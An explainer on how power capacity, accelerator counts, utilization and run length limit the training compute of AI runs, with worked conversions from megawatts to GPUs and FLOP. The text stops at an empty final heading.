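# How Power and Accelerator Budgets Limit the Size of AI Training Runs

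## What power, accelerators and time have to do with the size of a training run

A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model. Its maximum size depends on how many chips work on it, how fast they are, how much of that speed the software uses, and how long the developer lets them run. The chips need electricity, so the data center's power supply also limits the size of the run. Someone who knows a site's power capacity can therefore estimate the largest run it could support, and a government that limits power or chips also limits, more or less tightly, what developers can train.

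A language model is essentially a huge list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers usually then train the model on tasks whose results they can grade, such as writing code. Almost all of the work in both stages is multiplying and adding.

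An ordinary processor does that arithmetic slowly because it is built to handle varied instructions a few at a time. An accelerator gives up most of that flexibility in order to fit thousands of small units that multiply and add in parallel. This suits training, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers together. An accelerator also has very fast memory beside those units, so they spend less time waiting for data. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are all accelerators.

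The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. The total for a run is its training compute, in FLOP. The speed of a chip or a cluster is in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two are as different as distance and speed, and people mix them up constantly. One could also measure a run in chip-hours or in dollars, but an hour on a new chip buys several times as much calculation as an hour on an old one, and rental prices move. A FLOP count stays the same whichever machine does the work. (It does not measure how good the resulting model is. Better methods get more out of the same FLOP.)

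### Why developers keep adding compute

OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 1.8×10^19 FLOP to train in 2018, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), a translation of a New York Times article. GPT-2 took about 300 times as much a year later, and GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP in 2023, more than a million times as much as GPT-1. These are outside estimates, since the large companies do not publish the details.

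Training runs have grown because, over the past decade, models trained with more computation and more data have regularly turned out more capable, an empirical pattern the industry calls the scaling laws. Companies are betting that this pattern will continue, though nothing guarantees it. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues describe technology leaders in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* who expect whoever has the most computing power to build the most advanced systems and take the largest share of the profit.

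Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose data on chips and data centers are the source of much of what outsiders know about the subject, estimates that training compute grows four to five times a year. The growth is uneven. Epoch AI has pointed out, for example, that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. Training compute is also not precisely defined. If a developer uses one large model to write training text for another, it is unclear whether the first model's work belongs in the second model's total.

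### The formula

In words: the training compute of a run is the number of accelerators, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed which the run turns into useful calculation, times the number of seconds it lasts. As a formula:

C = N × F × U × T

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of accelerators, F the peak FLOP/s of one accelerator, U the utilization (a fraction between 0 and 1) and T the time in seconds. N is in turn the smaller of two numbers:

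N = min(accelerators owned, accelerators the power can run)

The number of accelerators a facility can run is its total power divided by the all-in power per accelerator, which is one chip's share of all the electricity used by the site.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 MW of facility power for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers, cabinets that hold 72 GPUs each. One megawatt runs about 370 of these GPUs, so the site can run about 370,000. If the developer owns 400,000, then 30,000 sit idle, and it needs more power to use them. If it owns only 300,000, about 190 MW goes unused until it gets more chips. Most of the practical difficulty comes from not knowing which situation a developer is in.

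Utilization is usually well below 1 because accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other accelerators, and large clusters also lose time to breakdowns. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 GPUs. At the H100's peak speed of about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, that would be 1.75×10^27 FLOP. The model's training compute is estimated at about 5×10^26 FLOP, which implies a utilization of roughly 29%. The estimates of hours and compute both rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, so the 29% may reflect an estimator's assumption more than a measurement.

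The same formula can be used to break down the growth in training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that in the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose about 1.6 times a year, or about 2.5 times a year together. Training compute grew four or five times a year, and longer runs account for most of the difference. Utilization has also risen by perhaps 1.1 times a year, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of the trend, though that figure is based on only 22 models. Because growth factors multiply, their contributions have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, larger and faster clusters account for about three fifths of the growth, longer runs for about a third (Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2018) and utilization for around 7%. These shares add up to almost exactly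 one partly by luck, since they come from different datasets, but the total does suggest that no large term is missing.

### What a megawatt figure refers to

Published power figures for chips and data centers can refer to rated chip power, IT power or facility power, which differ widely. Rated chip power is the maximum that one chip alone should draw, which is 700 watts for the H100. IT power covers all the computing equipment, which means the accelerators, the ordinary processors and memory in the same servers, and the switches that connect the servers. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. In its Grok 4 estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the 700 watts by 2.03 to get IT power and by a further 1.2 to get facility power, so each H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts, nearly two and a half times its rated power.

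Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Operators usually report it as an annual average, and Google's for 2025 was 1.09. The peak ratio matters more for how many chips a site can hold, because cooling uses the most electricity on the hottest days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless there is evidence about the particular site. A "one-gigawatt data center" can therefore have 1,000 MW of computing equipment or only about 700 MW, depending on whether the gigawatt refers to IT power or facility power.

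All of these figures are capacities, the most the equipment can draw. Actual draw is lower. Epoch AI assumes that an average training run draws about three quarters of peak power, so it estimates 310 GWh for Grok 4, compared with about 420 GWh at full power throughout. Across whole data centers, average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. Estimating the number of chips from a site's electricity bill as if it always ran at full capacity would therefore give a figure 20–40% too low.

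Sites use different chips, so analysts convert their hardware to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Most of the largest runs now use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to compute with. A GPU in a GB200 NVL72 server counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents also help to distinguish an accelerator budget from a power budget. An accelerator budget is a fixed stock of chips, so its FLOP/s never changes, but a power budget is a fixed number of megawatts, and its owner can get more FLOP/s from it by installing more efficient chips. Pilz and colleagues found that calculation per watt in the leading supercomputers grew about 1.34 times a year. At that pace, an owner who keeps buying new chips gets about 2.4 times the speed from the same megawatts after three years. The difference already shows in the record for the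 largest single site, which doubles every seven months in H100-equivalents but only every ten months in megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### The largest sites and the largest run

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, gives these figures for the three largest operating sites and the five largest planned ones.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Status |
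|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | operating |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | operating |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | operating |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | planned for 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, completed | 1,925 | planned for 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | planned for 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | planned for 2028 |
| Colossus 2, completed | 1,531 | planned for 2027 |

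With a peak PUE of 1.2 and average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, New Carlisle would use between 750 and 1,000 MW. That is about as much electricity as the city of San Diego uses, which averages about 800 MW.

The order at the top of the table is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI infers most of these power figures from visible cooling equipment or chip counts, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, a range that includes the estimates for the next two sites. New Carlisle has the most power but not the most compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI projected about 820,000 for New Carlisle in mid-2026.

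OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a current estimate. Internazionale puts it at almost 10^27 FLOP, more than fifty million times the compute used to train GPT-1 and about twice that used for Grok 4. An overview of Epoch AI's findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

Public information is enough to test that estimate of 10^27 FLOP against the formula. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 GPUs at Abilene over 90 to 120 days, but gives no source for the duration. A GB200 GPU peaks at about 5×10^15 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, 100,000 of them would perform 1.2×10^27 FLOP in 90 days and 1.6×10^27 in 120. A total of 10^27 would require utilization between 19% and 26%, which is low but believable. That is good agreement, since even the training compute estimates that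 Epoch AI labels "confident" can be off by a factor of three. If the estimate was based on the same GPU count, though, the agreement is only weak evidence that it is right.

The formula also helps catch mistakes. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* at one point describes the hardware as about 100,000 server racks. At about 140 kilowatts a rack, they would draw 14 GW, close to the combined IT power of all 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 1,400 racks.

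A training run does not have to use its whole site. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Abilene had about that much capacity from December 2025 and twice as much from late May 2026, so the run used either all of the operating site or half of it, depending on when it began.

### Why governments and researchers care

Anyone with a copy of a model's software or its trained parameters can duplicate it in minutes and send it abroad without outsiders noticing. A site with hundreds of megawatts of accelerators is much harder to hide. It needs land, a substation, and rows of outdoor backup generators and cooling units, all of which satellites can photograph. In the United States it also normally needs permits that local authorities put online. Even the fastest builders, who now go from empty land to a working data center in under two years, take long enough that outsiders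 have many months to watch the site grow and governments have time to decide whether to act. Pilz and colleagues therefore describe compute as both a driver of AI progress and a possible tool for governing it.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Data centers below 100 MW are the hardest to find. Epoch AI also often cannot tell which company is using a site, or how much of it, because AI developers rent much of their compute and tend to keep the terms secret.

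## Converting megawatts into accelerators

To convert a power figure into a number of accelerators, establish whether the figure is IT power or facility power. If it is facility power, divide it by the peak PUE to get IT power. Then divide the IT power by the amount each accelerator needs, which is its own rated power plus its share of everything else in the computer room. As formulas:

N = P_IT ÷ p

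P_IT = P_facility ÷ PUE

p = rated chip power × server overhead × other IT overhead

N is the number of accelerators, as before, and p is the IT power per accelerator. Server overhead is the power of a whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. Other IT overhead is the power of all the computing equipment divided by the power of the servers. Multiplying p by the PUE gives the all-in power per accelerator, and dividing facility power by this figure gives N in a single step.

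The arithmetic is easy, but people quote several different values for most of the inputs without saying which one they mean.

### IT power or facility power

The wording of a power figure often shows whether it means IT power or facility power. "Critical IT capacity" and "IT load" mean IT power, while a figure for a grid connection, an on-site power plant or a utility's supply normally means facility power. Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers includes both for a planned version of Stargate Abilene, which an analyst expected to have 2.2 GW of supplied power and 1.8 GW of critical IT capacity. Dividing the 2.2 GW by the IT power per chip would overstate the number of chips by 22%.

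Many announcements give a number of gigawatts without specifying the kind of power. If the number of chips is also public, dividing the power by that number usually shows which kind the company meant. Otherwise, it is best to calculate for both kinds and give a range.

The choice of PUE matters less, but it can change the result by up to a sixth. Epoch AI's 1.4 for operators other than hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies) is the average of two outside figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for data centers above 30 MW and 1.35 from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for sites with Nvidia chips. The 1.4 may be somewhat high for a new site built for AI. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the electricity industry's research institute, estimates that cooling and other non-IT loads add 10–30% to IT power in large AI data centers, equivalent to a PUE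 of 1.1–1.3.

Using the annual average PUE instead of the peak causes a smaller error. Epoch AI uses an average of 1.14 in a cost model of a hyperscaler's site with 1 GW of IT power. Using that figure instead of a peak of 1.2 would overstate the number of chips a grid connection can support by about 5%.

### The power each accelerator needs

Nvidia's own server for the 700 W H100, the DGX H100, holds eight of the GPUs together with two CPUs, memory, storage drives, network cards and the switches that connect the GPUs. Nvidia gives its maximum draw as 10.2 kW, of which the GPUs account for 5.6 kW. The server therefore draws up to 1,275 W per GPU, which makes the server overhead 1.82.

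The GB200 NVL72 is a server that fills a whole cabinet, or rack. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes 18 trays of four GPUs and two processors each, plus nine trays of switches. The 72 GPUs are rated at 1,200 W each, or 86.4 kW in total. The server maker HPE puts the whole rack at 132 kW, and its competitor Supermicro gives an operating range of 125–135 kW. At 132 kW, each GPU's share is 1.83 kW and the server overhead (rack power divided by rated GPU power) is 1.53.

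Other published figures would change the result. EPRI lists the B200, the GPU in these racks, at 1,000 W. Multiplying that by 1.53 gives 110 kW per rack, well below what either manufacturer states, so the factor matches their figures only with the 1,200 W rating. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses a rack design power of 120 kW, which would raise the number of GPUs per megawatt by a tenth.

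The GB200's lower overhead is probably due in part to liquid cooling, which removes 115 of the 132 kW of heat in HPE's GB200 rack and so reduces the power needed for fans. Fans inside a server run on its own power supply, so they count as IT power, whereas pumps and chillers outside it count towards the PUE. An air-cooled site can therefore have a misleadingly low PUE because some of its cooling counts as IT power.

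The last factor covers the equipment outside the servers, such as the switches between racks and the computers that manage the cluster. Epoch AI uses 1.14 for this, which it takes from Nvidia's reference design for GB200 clusters. The derivation is easy to repeat. According to Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a block of eight racks needs 1.2 MW. Eight racks at 132 kW draw 1.056 MW, and 1.2 divided by 1.056 is 1.14. The block has 576 GPUs, so each needs 2.08 kW of IT power. Multiplying 1,200 W by 1.53 and 1.14 gives 2.09 kW. (The two results agree because they share a source, so this checks the arithmetic and says little about real clusters.)

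| Power per GPU | H100 in a DGX server | B200 in a GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power | 0.70 kW | 1.20 kW |
| With its share of the server | 1.28 kW | 1.83 kW |
| With other IT equipment | 1.45 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 | 1.74 kW | 2.51 kW |
| Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 | 2.03 kW | 2.93 kW |
| GPUs per MW of IT power | 688 | 478 |
| GPUs per MW of facility power | 491–573 | 342–399 |

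At a PUE of 1.3 and the middle of its power range, a GB200 system needs about 2.7 kW of facility power per GPU, so one megawatt supports about 370 GPUs.

For servers from other companies, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 (1.53 times 1.14), which assumes that a Google or Amazon server has the same proportions as one particular Nvidia rack. For the H100, this method gives 700 W times 1.74, or 1.22 kW, about 16% less than the 1.45 kW in the table. EPRI gives about 1.5 kW for an H100 in a large cluster, which supports the table's figure and suggests that the shortcut's estimate is too low. A data sheet for the actual server is a better source where one exists.

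The type of chip matters more than any of these factors. EPRI lists the first phase of Amazon and Anthropic's campus in Indiana at 450 MW with 400,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, or about 1.1 kW per chip. An analyst who assumed GB200 servers would have estimated 167,000 GPUs. Newer Nvidia chips use more power each. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching* gives 135 kW for a GB300 rack and estimates 220 kW for the next generation, Vera Rubin, for which Nvidia has not published rack power. If the 1.14 multiplier still holds, a Rubin GPU needs about 3.5 kW of IT power, so a megawatt of facility power runs only about 220 of them, though each is much faster.

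### Two sites worked through

Suppose a company says it has a 150 MW site full of H100s. If that figure is facility power and the company is not a hyperscaler, dividing by a PUE of 1.4 leaves 107 MW for computing equipment, enough for about 74,000 GPUs at 1.45 kW each. A hyperscaler's PUE of 1.2 would leave 125 MW, enough for about 86,000. If the 150 MW is IT power, no PUE adjustment is needed and the site can run about 103,000.

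For comparison, EPRI reports that xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at its Colossus data center in Memphis, which then had a peak capacity of around 150 MW, or about 1.5 kW per GPU. This suggests that the 150 MW was IT power, although EPRI defines the power figures in its paper as including cooling. xAI may instead have fitted more chips into the facility than their rated power suggests. Whether that was possible depends on how much power the servers actually draw.

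A site with 1 GW of facility power and a PUE of 1.2 has 833 MW of IT power, enough for about 399,000 GPUs in GB200 NVL72 servers at 2.09 kW per GPU. At a PUE of 1.4, it has 714 MW, enough for about 342,000. The midpoint is about 370,000 GPUs in some 5,100 racks. If the 1 GW is IT power instead, the site can run about 478,000 GPUs, 40% more than the lowest estimate.

The plan for Abilene provides a rough check on these figures. EPRI reports 1.2 GW for 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the B200. That is 3.0 kW per GPU, close to the 2.93 kW in the table for a PUE of 1.4.

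### How much power the servers really draw

Rated power is a ceiling that manufacturers set so that customers install enough wiring and cooling. The best public measurements of the power that training actually uses come from *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which uses two datasets from servers with eight H100s and a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. Brookhaven National Laboratory recorded the power of a single server every five minutes while it trained models, sat idle or ran a stress test. Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company, had published readings taken about every two seconds on 1, 8 and 64 servers as part of an industry benchmark. The two datasets together contain 116,646 readings from nine training jobs.

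No job reached the 10.2 kW rating. The highest average was 7.79 kW, or 76% of the rating, for a language model with 13 billion parameters on the Brookhaven server. Training a version of GPT-3 on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kW per server. Image-recognition models used less, between 4.6 and 6.8 kW. The server drew 8.4 kW in Brookhaven's stress test, which ran the GPUs and processors at full load. The highest single reading in any training job was 8.76 kW, or 86% of the rating. An idle server drew 1.8 kW.

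Newkirk and colleagues also tested the usual ways of estimating energy use. Multiplying the server's rated power by the training time gave an average error of 37%. Using only the GPUs' rated power gave an error of 27%, since that leaves out the rest of the server. A statistical model they fitted to the measurements had an average error of 11%.

The largest of these jobs used 512 GPUs, while the biggest training runs use a hundred thousand or more, and bigger clusters may behave differently. The measurements also don't directly cover the GB200. Newkirk and colleagues point out that liquid cooling can let GPUs run faster and draw more power, so the gap between rated and real draw could be narrower in newer servers.

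*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts a server's average power draw over months of frontier training at 70–80% of its rated maximum. EPRI cites an estimate of around 70% for AI servers in general.

A 150 MW facility could power and cool Colossus's 100,000 H100s if xAI planned for the power the servers actually use. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues assume an average of 7.3 kW and a maximum of 8.5 kW for each eight-GPU server. After adding cooling for nearly the hottest conditions of the year and a 5% margin, they arrive at a design load of about 131 MW for 100,000 GPUs. The table above gives 174 MW for the same chips, even at the lower PUE. The public figures therefore don't settle whether Colossus's 150 MW was IT power alone or included cooling.

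### Why operators install extra chips, and what they risk

If a fifth of the power reserved for servers is never used, the operator earns nothing from that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that construction, including the building, land and utility works, costs about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, before any servers. Getting more power may take years, since the wait for a grid connection exceeds five years in some parts of the United States, according to Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues. Adding chips to use the spare capacity is much quicker.

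An operator who plans for 8.5 kW per H100 server instead of 10.2 kW can install 20% more servers. Planning for the average draw of 7.3 kW would allow 40% more, but the site would exceed its power supply whenever all the servers ran heavy workloads at once.

During training, the GPUs in a run calculate together and then wait together while they exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in step. In a data center with thousands of unrelated jobs, one job's peaks tend to coincide with another's troughs, but a single large training run has no such averaging. Newkirk and colleagues (2025) estimated from their measurements that the power draw of an 80,000-chip cluster would swing by about 24 MW within 20 milliseconds. Brief peaks can also exceed a rack's rating. Lenovo Press lists a GB300 rack at 135 kW with peaks of up to 155 kW.

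An operator who has installed too many chips can overload its electrical equipment and interrupt the run, or disturb the local grid. Batteries can absorb short peaks. If the overload lasts longer, for example because a new job uses the chips more intensively or a heat wave raises the cooling load, the operator has to slow the chips down.

The safer method is to limit the chips' power from the start. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster whose operators capped each GB200 GPU at 960 W, 80% of its 1,200 W rating. Each GPU runs a little more slowly, but the same supply powers more of them, and the operators calculated that the whole cluster would do around 11% more work than at the full rating. They deployed about 83,000 GPUs on roughly 118 MW of rack power, or 1.4 kW per GPU. An estimate based on the same 118 MW and HPE's 132 kW per rack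 would have been about 64,000 GPUs.

So a conversion based on rated power gives a low estimate, and the true number of GPUs at a site like this one can be nearly 30% higher. The extra GPUs add less than 30% more compute, though, because all the GPUs run below full power.

### Common mistakes

Dividing the megawatts by the estimated or reported number of chips reveals most conversion mistakes. If the result is far outside 2 to 3 kW of facility power per GPU for GB200 servers, or 1.3 to 2 kW for H100s, one of the inputs is probably wrong.

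The all-in power per accelerator already includes PUE, so dividing the facility's power by PUE first counts it twice. Dividing 1,000 MW by 1.3 to get IT power, and then by the all-in 2.7 kW, gives 285,000 GPUs instead of 370,000. At 2.7 kW each, 285,000 GPUs would use only 769 MW, leaving 231 MW unused. Applying the factor of 1.14 to the 1.74 is the same mistake, because the 1.74 already includes it.

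Dividing 150 MW by an H100's 700 W rating gives 214,000 GPUs, at least twice the right answer, because it leaves out the power used by everything except the chip. The sign of this mistake is a power per GPU equal to the number on the chip's data sheet.

The name "GB200" can refer to one GPU or two. Strictly, it is what Nvidia calls a superchip, one CPU joined to two GPUs, so an NVL72 rack has 36 GB200s and 72 GPUs. An order for 100,000 superchips would need about 540 MW of facility power, while 100,000 GPUs need 270 MW. But the industry often uses the name loosely. In Epoch AI's experience, "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, so doubling every such figure will often give the wrong count. Power per GPU can show which meaning is intended. The 83,000 "GB200s" in the capped cluster must be single GPUs, because if each were a pair, the 118 MW would leave only about 700 W per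 GPU, less than the 960 W that each was allowed to draw.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which works out to 0.86 kW for each. A real H100 needs 1.45 kW. The site needs less per H100-equivalent because its newer chips do more calculation per watt. H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, and the site has far fewer than 1.1 million physical GPUs.

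**Treating planned capacity as operating capacity** can cause a larger error than all the other mistakes combined. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* put Abilene at 240 MW, with plans for 1.2 GW, and Colossus at 350 MW, with plans for 1.5 GW. At 2.7 kW per GPU, Abilene's planned figure converts to about 440,000 GPUs and its operating figure to about 89,000. Dividing power by chip count will not reveal the error, because the planned figures for both usually match. Signs of the error are a completion year still in the future or a company reporting far fewer chips in use than the power would support. Grid planners face the same problem, according to Newkirk and colleagues (2025), and have to work out whether "100 MW of IT load" describes equipment already installed or includes later phases that the first one is supposed to pay for.

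## Converting accelerators into training compute

An analyst who knows the number of accelerators (N) still needs three terms to calculate training compute (C) with the formula C = N × F × U × T: the peak speed of each chip (F), the utilization (U) and the length of the run (T). The chip's data sheet gives the peak speed, though most list several. Developers seldom publish their utilization, so analysts usually assume about 30%. The developer chooses the length of the run, and analysts often assume 100 days.

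### Peak speed: number formats and sparsity

A chip can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits (binary digits), and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the chip's speed. According to Epoch AI, the H100 performs about 1×10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 2×10^15 with 8-bit numbers. A multiplication counts as one FLOP in either format, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training gets up to twice the training compute from the same chips and electricity. The real gain is a little smaller because developers still use 16-bit numbers for some steps that need more precision, such as adding up the adjustments to the parameters.

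Older and smaller runs often use 16-bit numbers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, in 16-bit. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examined models from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found only one, MiniMax-M2, that used 8-bit training.

Cluster speeds are comparable only if they refer to the same number format. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will reach 2×10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit precision with 9 GW. Epoch AI's example of a 10 GW cluster, worked through below, also comes to 2×10^22 FLOP/s, but in 8-bit precision, so the projected 2030 machine would be about twice as fast at the same precision.

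Sparsity can cause another error of a factor of two. Nvidia's recent GPUs can skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four numbers in a table are zeros. This doubles their peak speed, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled figure "with sparsity". Ordinary training rarely produces tables with so many zeros, so developers can't count on the higher figure. A GB200 NVL72 rack has a peak of 3.6×10^17 FLOP/s in 8-bit without sparsity, or 5×10^15 per GPU. The rack's peak is 7.2×10^17 in 8-bit with sparsity and about 1.8×10^17 in 16-bit without it. An analyst who applies the highest of these three rack figures to a run that used 16-bit numbers would overstate its compute by a factor of four.

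A chip's 8-bit speed should be twice its 16-bit speed, and this is worth checking. For the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu use 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit and 1.513×10^15 in 8-bit. The ratio is only 1.5, which suggests that the two figures come from different versions of the card. The mismatch has little effect on their results because only one AI model in their sample used 8-bit.

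### Why utilization is about 30%

Epoch AI found utilizations between 17% and 55% in its database of notable models, and estimates GPT-4's at about 34%. The usual assumption of 30% is a round number from the middle of that range.

Chips lose time waiting for memory or for one another, and the amount depends partly on the hardware. The H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100 but slower connections to other chips, and Denain and Wu also consider its memory worse. They therefore assume 15–35% utilization for ordinary training on H800s, lower than Epoch AI's usual assumption.

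A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it over many, and the chips have to wait for one another. The whole cluster also has to combine its parameter updates before the next step can start. A single slow chip or congested cable can therefore hold up all the rest.

Failures also reduce the compute a cluster delivers. While training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. When a GPU fails, the run normally stops, and the operators restart it from the last saved copy of the model, losing whatever the cluster had calculated since then. Meta restarted quickly enough to keep the cluster training more than 90% of the time.

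Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. At Meta's rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every half hour, and a cluster of 3.7 million every 50 seconds. The larger cluster could make no progress if it had to stop each time, so its operators would need to replace broken servers while the others kept running. Meta's record predates newer hardware such as the GB200, which may fail at a different rate.

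The utilization of the same Llama run can be calculated from published numbers. Sixteen thousand H100s at 1×10^15 FLOP/s each would perform about 1×10^26 FLOP in the run's 72 days. Epoch AI puts the model's training compute at 4×10^25 FLOP, so utilization was about 40%. Failures explain at most about a tenth of the lost capacity, and waiting for memory and for other chips must explain most of the rest.

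That 40% is a share of the H100's 16-bit peak. The same run reached 20% of the chip's 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 40% by the 8-bit peak would give twice the correct result, so a utilization figure is useful only together with the peak speed it refers to.

Utilization also depends on the stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, from reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave well as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, software or another model grades them, and the developer's system adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is most of the work. The model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and for each one the chips must reread the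 parameters from memory and do comparatively little arithmetic with them.

Denain and Wu assume a much lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. This uncertainty matters more as developers spend more on reinforcement learning each year. If a run spends half its chip time on pretraining at 30% utilization and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, its overall utilization is 20%, and applying the usual 30% to the whole run would overstate its compute by half.

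For a cluster with power-capped chips, like the one with 83,000 GPUs, the simplest adjustment is to use the actual number of chips and a somewhat lower utilization.

### Why runs last about 100 days

Epoch AI uses 100 days in its examples because Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3 and xAI's Grok 3 took about that long to train. GPT-4 probably did too. Runs have lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010 among notable models, according to one Epoch AI estimate, and by 26–50% a year according to a later one. Many runs now exceed 100 days. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow to 10–20% a year through 2030 and thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely.

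A developer with a fixed cluster could get three times the training compute by training for 300 days, so it may seem odd that few do. The main reason is that training methods keep improving, and a developer has to fix most of its methods at the start of a run. A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, and compare runs of different lengths that finish on the same day. The longer run has to start earlier, with older methods. Relative to a run of 100 days, the value of a run of T days is then

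(T ÷ 100) × 3^(−(T − 100) ÷ 365)

For 200 days this gives 1.5, and for 300 days about 1.6. The maximum comes at around 330 days, after which extending the run produces a worse model than starting a shorter run later. Tripling the length of the run gets the developer only 64% more and occupies the cluster for 200 more days, in which it could have trained two other models. The calculation slightly understates the value of long runs, since developers can adopt some improvements partway through. The best length would be longer if methods improved more slowly, for example about 530 days if they only halved the compute needed each year.

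A long run also leaves the developer with nothing to sell until it ends, and a mistake in the data or the design may not show up for months. Very short runs are unattractive because the developer has to find several times as many chips and the power to run them. In its projections for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that training runs will last two to nine months.

### From 10 GW to 5×10^28 FLOP

Epoch AI calculated how large a training run 10 GW of facility power could support. It chose 10 GW because it expects training clusters to reach about that size by the end of the decade. The example spreads the cluster over 23 sites. All the steps of the conversion are public.

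A GB200 NVL72 rack draws 132 kW. Epoch AI adds 10% for computing equipment outside the racks and multiplies by a PUE of 1.35:

132 kW × 1.1 × 1.35 ≈ 196 kW per rack

10 GW ÷ 196 kW ≈ 51,000 racks

51,000 racks × 72 ≈ 3.7 million GPUs

Each rack has a peak speed of 3.6×10^17 FLOP/s in 8-bit without sparsity, so the cluster's peak is

51,000 × 3.6×10^17 ≈ 1.8×10^22 FLOP/s

which Epoch AI rounds to 2×10^22. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and at 30% utilization the run comes to

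1.8×10^22 × 0.30 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 4.8×10^28 FLOP

or about 5×10^28, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4. When Epoch AI made this calculation in 2025, the 3.7 million GPUs would have roughly matched the combined speed of all the AI chips in use in the world. The racks alone would have cost about $150 billion.

The calculation can also start from the model's size and training data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Only active parameters count because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Epoch AI gives the example of a hypothetical model with 4 trillion active parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training it would take 6 × (4×10^12) × (2×10^15) = 4.8×10^28 FLOP, the same as the hardware estimate. Epoch AI chose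 the model to fit the cluster, so the match is not an independent check. The method is useful when a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data but not the chips used. For example, Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters, on more than 30 trillion tokens, which implies at least 5×10^25 FLOP.

### The reference conversion

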